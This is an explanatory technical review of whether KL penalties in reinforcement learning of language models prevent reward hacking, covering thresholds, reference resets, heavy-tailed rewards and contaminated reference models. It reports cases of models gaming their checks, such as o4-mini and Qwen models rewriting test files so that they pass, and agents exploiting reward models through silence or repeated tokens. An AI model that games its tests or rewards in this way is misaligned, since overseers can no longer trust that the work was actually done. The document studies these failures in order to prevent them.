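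Some developers drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, as recent large models trained without one, and Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI, as one that kept it for stability. They cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and write that developers have therefore abandoned it on tasks with rule-based rewards. Dymetman notes that when β is 0, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. An exploit's rarity then affects only how soon it takes over.

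Even the published coefficients may overstate the protection, because many programs do not apply the penalty in the form the theory assumes. Shah and colleagues compare applying it in the reward with applying it in the loss. Subtracting the log ratio of policy to reference probability from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the correct gradient on average. The usual implementation of GRPO instead adds a different estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, which gives an incorrect gradient even though the estimate itself is correct on average.

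*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives a formula in which this version of the penalty pushes on each sampled token with strength β(π_ref/π − 1), where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. When the policy favours a token that the reference model almost never chooses, the ratio is close to zero and the push against the token is close to β, which it can't exceed however improbable the token is. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward would deduct β times about 13 nats for a token that the reference model chooses one time in a million.

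If an exploit consists of a single one-in-a-million token with a reward advantage of 1, and β = 0.1, this version of the penalty balances the reward when the exploit's share reaches about 90%. Under the exact objective, the ceiling is 2.2%. The exploit's rarity therefore provides almost no protection under this version once β is well below the reward advantage.

Shah and colleagues also examine a third version, which adds the log ratio itself to the loss. The average gradient of this term is zero, so on average it has no effect at any β. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way at four coefficients, and only the run at 0.1 was stable.

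### Evidence that a penalty does more than delay

A strong enough penalty does seem to suppress cheating in practice. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments on programming tasks whose grader the model could exploit. Without a penalty, the model hacked the reward 49.8% of the time when its instructions at evaluation matched those used in training. Increasing the weight of a reverse-KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every set of instructions. The ceiling predicts this when correct solutions are also rare under the reference model. The penalty prevented a takeover mostly because it kept the model from learning, and a developer who wanted higher accuracy would have had to reduce the penalty's weight.

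Ackermann and colleagues found a case on GSM8K that is more favourable to the penalty. They replaced the rule-based answer check with grades from a small language model, which sometimes gave high marks for strange formatting. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. Training with this judge and no penalty reduced this to 1.9%, while training with β = 0.05 raised it to 55.5%. With the rule-based reward, the penalty made little difference to the same model (72.4% against 72.9%), but it reduced a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

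According to the table, a coefficient of 0.05 with 2 points for a correct answer could prevent a takeover only if the exploit were rarer than 1 in 2 × 10^17. Yet the penalty worked, at least until the end of the run. The exploit's advantage may have been far smaller than 2 points, because the judge also gave full marks to correct answers. Or the run may have ended before a delayed takeover could happen. A single final accuracy isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the experiment shows that a penalty that is weak by this calculation can still make a large difference within a run of ordinary length.

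### Moving the reference model

A ceiling also stops legitimate improvement, which gives developers a reason to remove it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes ProRL, a method for long training runs, as a response to training that stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference dominates the objective. In the equation for ℓ, this stall happens when β(ℓ + L) has grown to match the reward advantage. The remedy in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimizer's internal state. The method keeps a KL penalty because it stabilizes training, preserves variety in the outputs, and limits overfitting to false reward signals, but each reset also lets the policy move further toward outputs that those signals favor.

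Ackermann and colleagues derive the effect on the optimum. If the first round of training converges, the policy is the reference model tilted by exp(r/β). The second round tilts that policy by the same factor again, so after k rounds the result is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β).

This is the optimum for a single round with coefficient β/k. For the one-in-a-million exploit, a coefficient of 0.2 is almost three times the critical value, and with a fixed reference model the exploit would stay very rare. With resets, it overtakes honest answers in the third round:

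| Round at β = 0.2 | Equivalent β with a fixed reference | Exploit share at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.067 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 99.8% |

Each round adds Δr/β to the log odds, which is 5 nats here. The takeover happens in the round given by β divided by its critical value, rounded up. Increasing the coefficient fivefold, to 1, would delay the takeover only to the 14th round. With resets, no coefficient prevents the takeover permanently if training continues and the exploit keeps its reward advantage.

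Rounds that stop before converging each add less but take less time. A round lasting T units of time adds (Δr/β)(1 − e^(−βT)). With no penalty, takeover happens at t = 13.8. At β = 0.2, resetting every 25 units delays it to 57.5, about four times as late, but resetting every 5 units delays it only to 21.3, and resetting every unit only to 15.2. Frequent resets therefore remove most of the delay as well as the ceiling.

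In the limit, the reference is always the most recent policy. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes this case for a model that mixes several strategies for solving problems and receives a reward of 1 for each success. The log odds between two strategies change at a constant rate, equal to the difference in their average success divided by β, so β affects only the speed of the change.

Some published coefficients are of this kind. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* uses β = 0.04, but in the paper's experiments without a pretrained model, the penalty applies to the divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. Without the penalty, training collapsed when the reward came only at the end of each attempt. The penalty stabilizes training there, but its coefficient should not be converted into a threshold.

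Retraining the reward model on new human judgments of the current policy's responses can lower the reward for an exploit that the policy has started to use. Resetting only the reference leaves that reward unchanged and reduces the penalty on the exploit. Gao and colleagues considered repeated rounds of retraining. Assuming that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, they calculated that splitting a run into k rounds raises the final gold score by b · d · ln k.

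### Why resets can still improve the true reward

If resets only lowered the effective β, they should produce more exploitation of a flawed reward, or at best the same results as a smaller coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues found better results. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a learned reward model, reset the reference every 200 steps, and judged the summaries with a stronger "gold" reward model. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the human-written ones.

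| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They tested the equivalence directly by comparing a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps, when the theory predicts similar optima, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the fixed coefficients they tried for Pythia 1B matched the resets. They also kept the original reference and divided β by the round number, which gives the same optimum as resets in every round. This did better than a constant coefficient, but not as well as resets.

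Their explanation concerns the path of training. They argue that reward hacking often means reaching a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where small changes to the model's parameters would lose much of the reward. Stochastic gradient descent tends to drift towards flatter regions, mostly late in a round, after the reward has stopped rising. In their runs, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset. As it fell again, so did the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses. Each round therefore started from a policy on which the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy nearby. They then penalized the size of the gradient directly, instead of using the KL penalty.

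Since the exact optima are identical, a difference in gold reward means at least one of the two runs was not at its optimum. The paper's account of the path could explain this. The implementation may also be a cause, because it adds the KL estimate to the loss, and Shah and colleagues found that both common estimates give the wrong gradient when used this way. The derivation of β/k assumes the exact penalty, so it need not hold for this version.

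The advantage of resets also depended on the task. On AlpacaFarm, which consists of general instructions, the win rates with resets and with a fixed penalty were 17.4% and 16.9% for the smallest of three Qwen models, 27.1% and 27.6% for the middle one, and 49.2% and 52.8% for the largest.

None of these experiments followed a rare exploit through successive resets, so the prediction that such an exploit takes over in a particular round remains untested. In the summarization runs, the reward model's errors affected many ordinary summaries, and a policy could avoid some of them by settling in a flatter region. A program that reads a test suite's stored answers gets full reward every time and may be as stable as an honest solution, so flatness offers no obvious protection against it.

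## The view that the threshold protects little

The examples so far have assumed a reward advantage of about 1 and a tiny probability of the exploit under the reference model. The ceiling and the delay depend on these numbers, and critics question both assumptions. If the reward has no upper limit, the advantage can outgrow any penalty. If the reference model already gives the exploit a moderate probability, L is small, and a β large enough to suppress the exploit also keeps the model from learning much else.

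### Rewards with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, that probability multiplied by exp(sx) grows without limit for every positive s. If rewards under the reference model have a heavy tail, Z is infinite at every β, so the exponential tilt does not exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

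Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then gain any amount of reward at almost no divergence. To construct such a policy, pick a high reward t and a constant c smaller than t. Start from the reference model and scale up all responses with a reward above t by the same factor, until their total probability is c/t. Scale down the other responses to make room. The responses above t now contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward, however large t is. If p(t) is their total probability under the reference model, the divergence is

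(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / p(t) ] + (1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t) / (1 − p(t)) ].

As t grows, 1 − c/t and 1 − p(t) both approach 1, so the right-hand part vanishes. The left-hand part is less than (c/t) · ln[1/p(t)]. With a heavy tail, ln[1/p(t)] grows more slowly than t, so this part vanishes too.

The table applies the construction with c = 1 to two reward distributions. In one, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail. In the other, it is exp(−t), which is just light enough to count as light-tailed.

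| t | Share of responses above t | Reward gained, tail 1/t³ | KL, tail 1/t³ | Reward gained, tail exp(−t) | KL, tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.34 | 0.37 nats | 1.00 | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 1.48 | 0.082 nats | 1.00 | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 0.013 nats | 1.00 | 0.99 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in average reward takes less and less KL divergence as the reward cutoff c rises. For example, giving responses with rewards above a million a total probability of 0.0067% raises the average reward by 100 and adds 0.002 nats of KL divergence.

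If the exploit is defined as all responses with a reward above t, then for the tail 1/t³, L is about 3 ln t and the reward advantage is about 1.5t. The threshold β, at which always giving such responses scores the same as never giving them, is 2.0 for t = 10, 72 for t = 1,000, and about 36,000 for t = 1,000,000. So for any β the developer chooses, there is a t high enough that always giving these responses scores better than never giving them.

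Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true utility V, which is what the developers want, and an error X. If V is light-tailed, its average cannot rise much while the divergence is small. If X is heavy-tailed, a policy can then get an enormous reward with no more true utility than the reference model. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very rarely gives a response with an extreme reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

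Many other policies also score arbitrarily well, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also raise true utility. They are more pessimistic about a KL budget, under which V has an upper limit but the proxy reward does not. They imagine a policy with three settings: the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it cheats, and how extreme the cheating is. More extreme cheating raises the reward but uses more divergence, so the policy must cheat less often or give up some quality. Once the reward from cheating is large, giving up quality loses much less reward than cheating less often.

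In the row for t = 1,000, the reference model produces a suitable response once in a billion attempts, so a run of two million samples would probably not include one to reinforce. If it did, a developer could easily notice a reward of 1,000 among rewards close to 1.

### When the error has a light tail

If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, the penalty works much better. The tilt splits into two factors, exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the optimum raises V just as it would if the reward had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true utility then grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided V has no upper bound. If V and X are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the optimum raises the mean of V by 4/β and the mean of X by 1/β, so 80% of any gain in average reward is a gain in true utility, however weak the penalty.

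They think real reward models violate the independence assumption, and they give an example to show how much it matters. Let true utility V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the error X be normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error then has a light tail and averages zero at every level of V. At β = 0.1, the optimum has an average reward of about 41 but an average V of only about 0.9, whereas without the error V would average 10. As β falls further, the average V rises only towards 1, because only responses with V between −1 and 1 can have large errors. Kwa and colleagues discuss the example for a selection rule that keeps only responses above a reward cut-off, and state that V tends to 0. By the same reasoning, the limit under that rule should also be 1, but their main point still holds, since optimizing harder soon stops improving true utility.

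They use this kind of dependence to explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed, which independent light-tailed errors would not produce. A policy that shifts toward responses with high errors may produce ones that people dislike for the same reasons the reward model overrates them.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated the simpler method of drawing N samples and keeping the one with the highest reward, with N up to 65,536. With normal error, true utility rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student's t error, both heavy-tailed, true utility rose at first and then declined, usually once N passed 100 or 1,000. With Lévy error, which has infinite variance, selection hardly improved true utility at any N.

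### Tests of real reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on the tails of actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat, an open chat model, with Starling. Pythia's rewards on random tokens and Starling's rewards on Llama's responses looked approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's rewards on random tokens was ambiguous, but Llama is a much more realistic reference model than one that generates random tokens.

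Since 16,000 responses would probably miss a one-in-a-million exploit, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text directly by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the reward. Researchers first developed this method to find strings that make chat models ignore their safety training. After 1,000 steps on a sequence of 133 tokens, the best result had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1339.70 under Llama, or about −10 nats per token. That is almost as improbable as picking each token at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000.

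They then considered a policy that gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. Its divergence is 0.01 · (1339.70 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats. They print the gain in average reward as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that product is 0.01905. Adding 0.3329 instead gives 0.02571, so the average reward of Llama's ordinary responses is probably −0.3329, printed without its minus sign. The reward advantage is then 2.5706, and dividing it by 1339.70 gives a critical β of about 0.0019. With the sign as printed, the critical β would be 0.0014.

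Both figures are far below most KL coefficients in use. If ordinary rewards are normally distributed, shifting toward better ordinary responses with the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats would raise the average reward by about 5.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.026 for the exploit.

The critical β of 0.0019 still overstates the threat because it uses the mean reward of honest answers. At that β, one point of reward adds about 520 nats to an answer's log-weight, so the honest answers' effective reward is well above their mean. If β is 0.001, about half the critical value, and one in a million of Llama's honest answers scores above 0.92, those answers alone outweigh the exploit. If one in a million scores above 2.24, the exploit does not overtake the honest answers at any β.

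The search found one sequence, and many similar gibberish sequences may score equally well. Counting them all lowers L, but a billion equally good and equally probable sequences would reduce it by only 21 nats, from 1,340 to 1,319.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search could still find something worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report an attack that works directly on tokens. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to raise its score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received the policy's raw token IDs without the prompt, so outputs could score highly even if they were nonsense as text. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its reference, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The reward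 distribution also developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Few developers would feed a reward model this way, so the experiment shows that training can find extreme rewards where they exist, but it is weaker evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

The same team agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they also made the tail heavier by raising each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses. Under the KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model again rose and then collapsed. But an eighth power turns a reward of 3 into 6,561, so β = 1 became a very weak penalty for high-scoring responses. Either the change in scale or the heavier tail could therefore have caused some of the collapse.

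Kwa and colleagues produced the failure in a full training run by adding an artificial, heavy-tailed error to the reward that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a controller that targeted a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they consisted largely of "the", and the reward exceeded a billion. The researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

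### Bounded rewards

The simplest reply to the argument from heavy tails is to limit the reward. If no two responses differ in reward by more than M, the tilt cannot change the odds between them by more than a factor of exp(M/β), so every exploit with L above M/β stays in the minority. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 meets this condition with M = 1.

However, the reward limit has to be small compared with β. If rewards are clipped at 1,000, the policy in the last row of the earlier table still gains about 1.0 with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Even a reward range of 10 with β = 0.1 allows any exploit with L below 100 nats.

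Clipping can also introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. If the developer clips the profit, the reward no longer reflects the full size of very large gains and losses, which may matter most. Clipping does less harm where the reward is already a stand-in for something else, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

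The heavy-tail argument is therefore weak for a verifier or a tightly clipped reward model. In those cases, the protection depends on how improbable the exploit is under the reference model.

### Why an imitator allows what people would never do

The KL penalty measures departure from the reference model, which only imitates the people who wrote its training text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. If people never do a certain thing and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, the imitator is still an almost perfect model of people, since KL(people‖imitator) is about a millionth of a nat. A policy that always does this thing is 13.8 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the people. The exploit's L is finite only because the imitator's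 uncertainty leaves the exploit some probability.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator should be unsure in new situations, and they prove a theorem about an ideal imitator. It considers every computer program that could have produced the behavior it has seen, gives each one a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. This method, Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, but it formalizes very careful prediction that favors simple explanations.

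The proof relies on programs that change their behavior after some event. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes identical predictions until an event first happens, and from then on chooses whatever actions earn the most reward. Both programs fit all data from before the event equally well, so the longer one keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one, where Δ is the number of extra bits. When the event occurs, the imitator gives reward-maximizing behavior a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy can therefore adopt that behavior with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 0.69 · Δ nats.

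By the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a limited divergence of the imitator. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the event and one further number, plus a constant. It does not depend on how safely the imitated people behaved or how much data the imitator saw. With more data, only more complicated events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

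Behavior that takes 20 extra bits to describe has an L of at most about 13.9 nats, like the one-in-a-million exploit. Under the threshold rule, with a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.05, the penalty holds back anything that needs more than about 29 bits, which is less than four bytes of code. A program that searches for the best actions would surely be longer, so the theorem is not very threatening for a single reward of 1.

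A reward exploit is harder to stop when one episode contains many rewards, because the KL penalty for changing behavior applies once while the policy collects the reward repeatedly. Suppose the change takes 1,000 bits (693 nats) of KL divergence and then earns an extra reward of 1 on every task. If all the tasks belong to one episode, the critical β reaches 0.05 after 35 tasks and 0.1 after 70, so a β large enough for short episodes may be too small for long ones.

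### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a version of Mixtral, an open language model, that had no instruction training. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model.

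A fixed penalty was hard to tune. When the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the researchers raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. A sharp threshold would produce this difficulty. The researchers switched to a KL budget for the whole episode, built into the network so that the agent could not exceed it. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

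With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens of an episode. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success. In both cases it used most of its budget in the first few replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue.

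The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one with less optimization and found it more complex.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

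With a KL divergence of 10 nats, a policy can always show a behavior that has a probability of one in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent while a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real conversations, although it was at most 10 nats from Mixtral.

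They also ran longer conversations with the same total budget. Silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the smaller budget per token might be expected to make the agent behave more like Mixtral. This agrees with the calculation for long episodes, since the agent incurs the KL divergence only once and then benefits for longer.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor, the agent was too weak to plan anything catastrophic, and the researchers did not test whether behavior that maximizes reward is usually simple to describe. Silence was also a fairly easy strategy to find. The result does show that, with a real language model as the base, a policy that has started a strange pattern can continue it while adding almost nothing to the KL penalty.

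### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference model. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, a person chooses the action instead.

Suppose three equally plausible explanations put the probability of an exploit at one in 1,000, one in a million, and zero. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and gets about one in 3,000, so L is 8.0 nats. The cautious imitator takes the lowest probability, zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from that imitator can use the exploit.

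If the true explanation is in the set, which holds with high probability when the set is large enough, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Any KL budget measured against the imitator then also holds against the demonstrators. Cohen and others proved earlier that the cube of the imitator's probability of asking for help, summed over all time, is finite, so it asks less and less often.

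Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so the proposal has no experimental support. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also guarantees only that an exploit is no more probable than it is among the demonstrators, who may sometimes cheat.

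### Contaminated reference models

Cheating in the training data can make an exploit much more probable under the reference model. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning, then use the result as the reference for the KL penalty. If some of those answers contain cheating, the reference model learns to cheat too. In their multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately put 3% of the supervised training target on wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and the network's hack fraction was already about 13% before any reinforcement learning.

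Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a case where the contamination arose by accident. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution file and the test file, so it could either solve the puzzle or change the test so that it always passed. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated, often when it could not find a solution.

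Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on o4-mini's answers before reinforcement learning. All of them almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after this training, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

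Three small models were each trained on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, to separate the effect of contamination from that of the amount of data. In all three models, cheating started later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. In one model, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% at every proportion. In the other two, it levelled off at about 19% and 40% with 5% cheats, and reached 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

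The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues deleted every cheating answer from the 15,599 and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried.

The next table shows how contamination affects the threshold for an exploit with a reward advantage of 1 over failed attempts. The last column gives the largest factor by which training at the β in the preceding column can raise the odds of a correct answer that earns the same reward.

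| Reference probability of the exploit | L (nats) | Critical β | β that keeps the exploit at 1% | Largest increase in the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.072 | 0.108 | 10,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.109 | 0.217 | 100 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.145 | 0.433 | 10 times |
| 1.2% | 4.4 | 0.227 | none | none |

Raising the exploit's probability under the reference model from one in a million to one in 1,000 halves L and doubles the critical β. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then cheats 96% of the time instead of 2.2%. A developer can use a larger β, but holding the exploit at 1% then gives up nearly all of the benefit of training. If the reference model exactly matched the 1.2% exploit rate in its training data, no positive β would bring the rate down to 1%, because the tilt never makes a response with the highest reward less likely than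 it was before training.

This does not mean that the threshold explains Khalifa and colleagues' results. They report the starting rates of cheating only as close to zero, which could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million. A cheat also earned the same reward as a correct solution, so at the penalized optimum the ratio of cheats to correct solutions would be the same as in the reference model. If the reference model cheated on 1.2% of attempts and solved 30% honestly, cheats would make up only about 4% of accepted answers at any β. But models that had solved puzzles honestly switched to cheating, so training moved them away from that ratio.

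A prompt can have the same effect as contaminated data. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt, so if the prompt describes an exploit, the exploit becomes more probable under both, and the policy can use it with little divergence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught models about exploits before reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows this approach in two versions of its experiments. In one, the system prompt describes how the exploits work. In the other, the models first train on synthetic documents about how the testing environment runs programs. These documents stand in for what a model might learn from ordinary text, where material about test suites and their weaknesses is easy to find.

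Khalifa and colleagues also tried prompts that forbid changing the test. Cheating fell below 20%, but the stricter prompt reduced honest success to zero and the milder one left it near 40%. Filtering the data worked better, and it needs an exact check of each answer only once, before training. But it can only remove cheats that the check recognizes. It can't remove the behavior in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because the data contains no examples of it. The imitator allows that behavior in exactly the situations its training data doesn't cover.

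## Whether real training reaches the calculated optimum

Some of Khalifa and colleagues' models did not end at the calculated optimum, because they switched from honest solutions to cheats that earned the same reward. The ceiling, the delay and the threshold all describe the exact optimum or an idealized path towards it. The closer a real run comes to either, the better they predict it.

### How much reward training leaves behind

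Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this distance for two language models. Their yardstick is the largest gain in mean reward at a given divergence, which equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. To see why, take logarithms of the tilt, which gives, for every response,

r(y) = β ln[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β ln Z.

We average both sides over the optimum's responses, then over the reference model's, and subtract the second result from the first. The constant cancels, leaving the gain on one side and β times the sum of the two divergences on the other.

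To estimate the gain and divergence for a prompt, one draws responses from the reference model, scores each with a reward r, and weights it by exp(r/β). The gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. The divergence is the weighted average of r/β minus the logarithm of the average weight. Repeating this for values of β between 0.01 and 10 traces the best possible reward at each divergence.

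The team did this with 10,000 responses per prompt on two tasks. For BeaverTails, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, they used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with a reward model trained on safety preferences. For summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, they used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared the limit with best-of-N sampling for N up to 10,000 and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, each run over a range of settings.

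| Method | Largest gain, BeaverTails | Share of limit | Largest gain, TL;DR | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

Each figure is the largest gain a method reached anywhere in the range of divergences that the limit covers, which ends at 9.14 nats on BeaverTails and 7.96 on TL;DR, so the rows don't compare policies at equal divergence. On the curves, which do, both algorithms stayed well below the limit at every divergence tested. The PPO figure for TL;DR is also on the high side, because the two highest runs were too noisy for the main comparison. The next best run gained 0.187.

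Part of best-of-N's near-perfect score follows from how the limit was estimated. A divergence estimated from n samples cannot exceed ln n, the value it reaches when all the weight sits on the single best sample. For 10,000 samples the maximum is 9.21 nats, just above the 9.14 where the BeaverTails curve stops. At that end, the estimated limit is the best reward among 10,000 responses, averaged over prompts, which is also what best-of-N with N = 10,000 measures. The agreement at smaller N is better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee it there. A sample of 10,000 would usually miss a one-in-a-million exploit, so a training run that found one could rise above the curve.

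The sweeps also show that β did little to determine the outcome. If every run reached its optimum, runs with the same β would end with the same gain, and a smaller β would always give a larger gain. On BeaverTails, four PPO runs with β = 0.05 reached largest gains of 0.918, 1.809, 1.908 and 1.924, depending on the learning rate and other training settings. On TL;DR, the GRPO runs with β between 0.05 and 0.1 gained 0.249 to 0.282, while those with β of 0.001 or less gained 0.175 to 0.225. The number of responses per prompt also varied, so β may not be the only cause, but the trend is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

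### What a shortfall means for an exploit

The identity J(q) = β[ln Z − KL(q‖π*)] implies that a policy with the same divergence from the reference model as the optimum, but with g less expected reward, is g/β nats from the optimum. For example, suppose rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with variance 1, and the optimum's divergence from that model is 8 nats. Then β = 0.25, and the optimum raises the mean reward by 4. A policy with the same divergence that raises it by only 3 is 4 nats from the optimum.

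For the one-in-a-million exploit at β = 0.1, a policy that never cheats is only 0.02 nats from the optimum and one that always cheats is 3.8 nats away, so a run that falls 4 nats short could be doing either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not look for exploits, and their figures do not show in which direction their runs missed the optimum. The figures do show that the gap between trained policies and the optimum can be as large as the difference between a model that rarely cheats and one that always does.

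A policy that falls short of the calculated limit on the reward model's score may also have optimized the reward model's errors less thoroughly, which would make the calculated exploit share an overestimate. This depends on why training falls short, because some causes increase the exploit share.

### Errors in the gradient of the penalty

Many programs meant to optimize the penalized objective follow a different gradient because of how they estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let w be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The plain estimate of the divergence is −ln w. A second estimate, due to John Schulman, is w − 1 − ln w. Both have the right average because w averages 1 over the policy's own tokens, but the second varies less and is never negative.

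When the parameters change, the estimated divergence changes for two reasons: the estimate for each response moves, and the policy samples different responses. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the second effect, and adding it to the loss captures only the first. For the plain estimate, the first effect averages zero, so subtracting it from the reward loses nothing. In every other combination something is missing. Shah and colleagues compared all four:

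| Estimate | Where the program applies it | Gradient correct on average? | Behavior in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln w | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| −ln w | Loss | No | Unstable |
| w − 1 − ln w | Reward | No | Collapsed |
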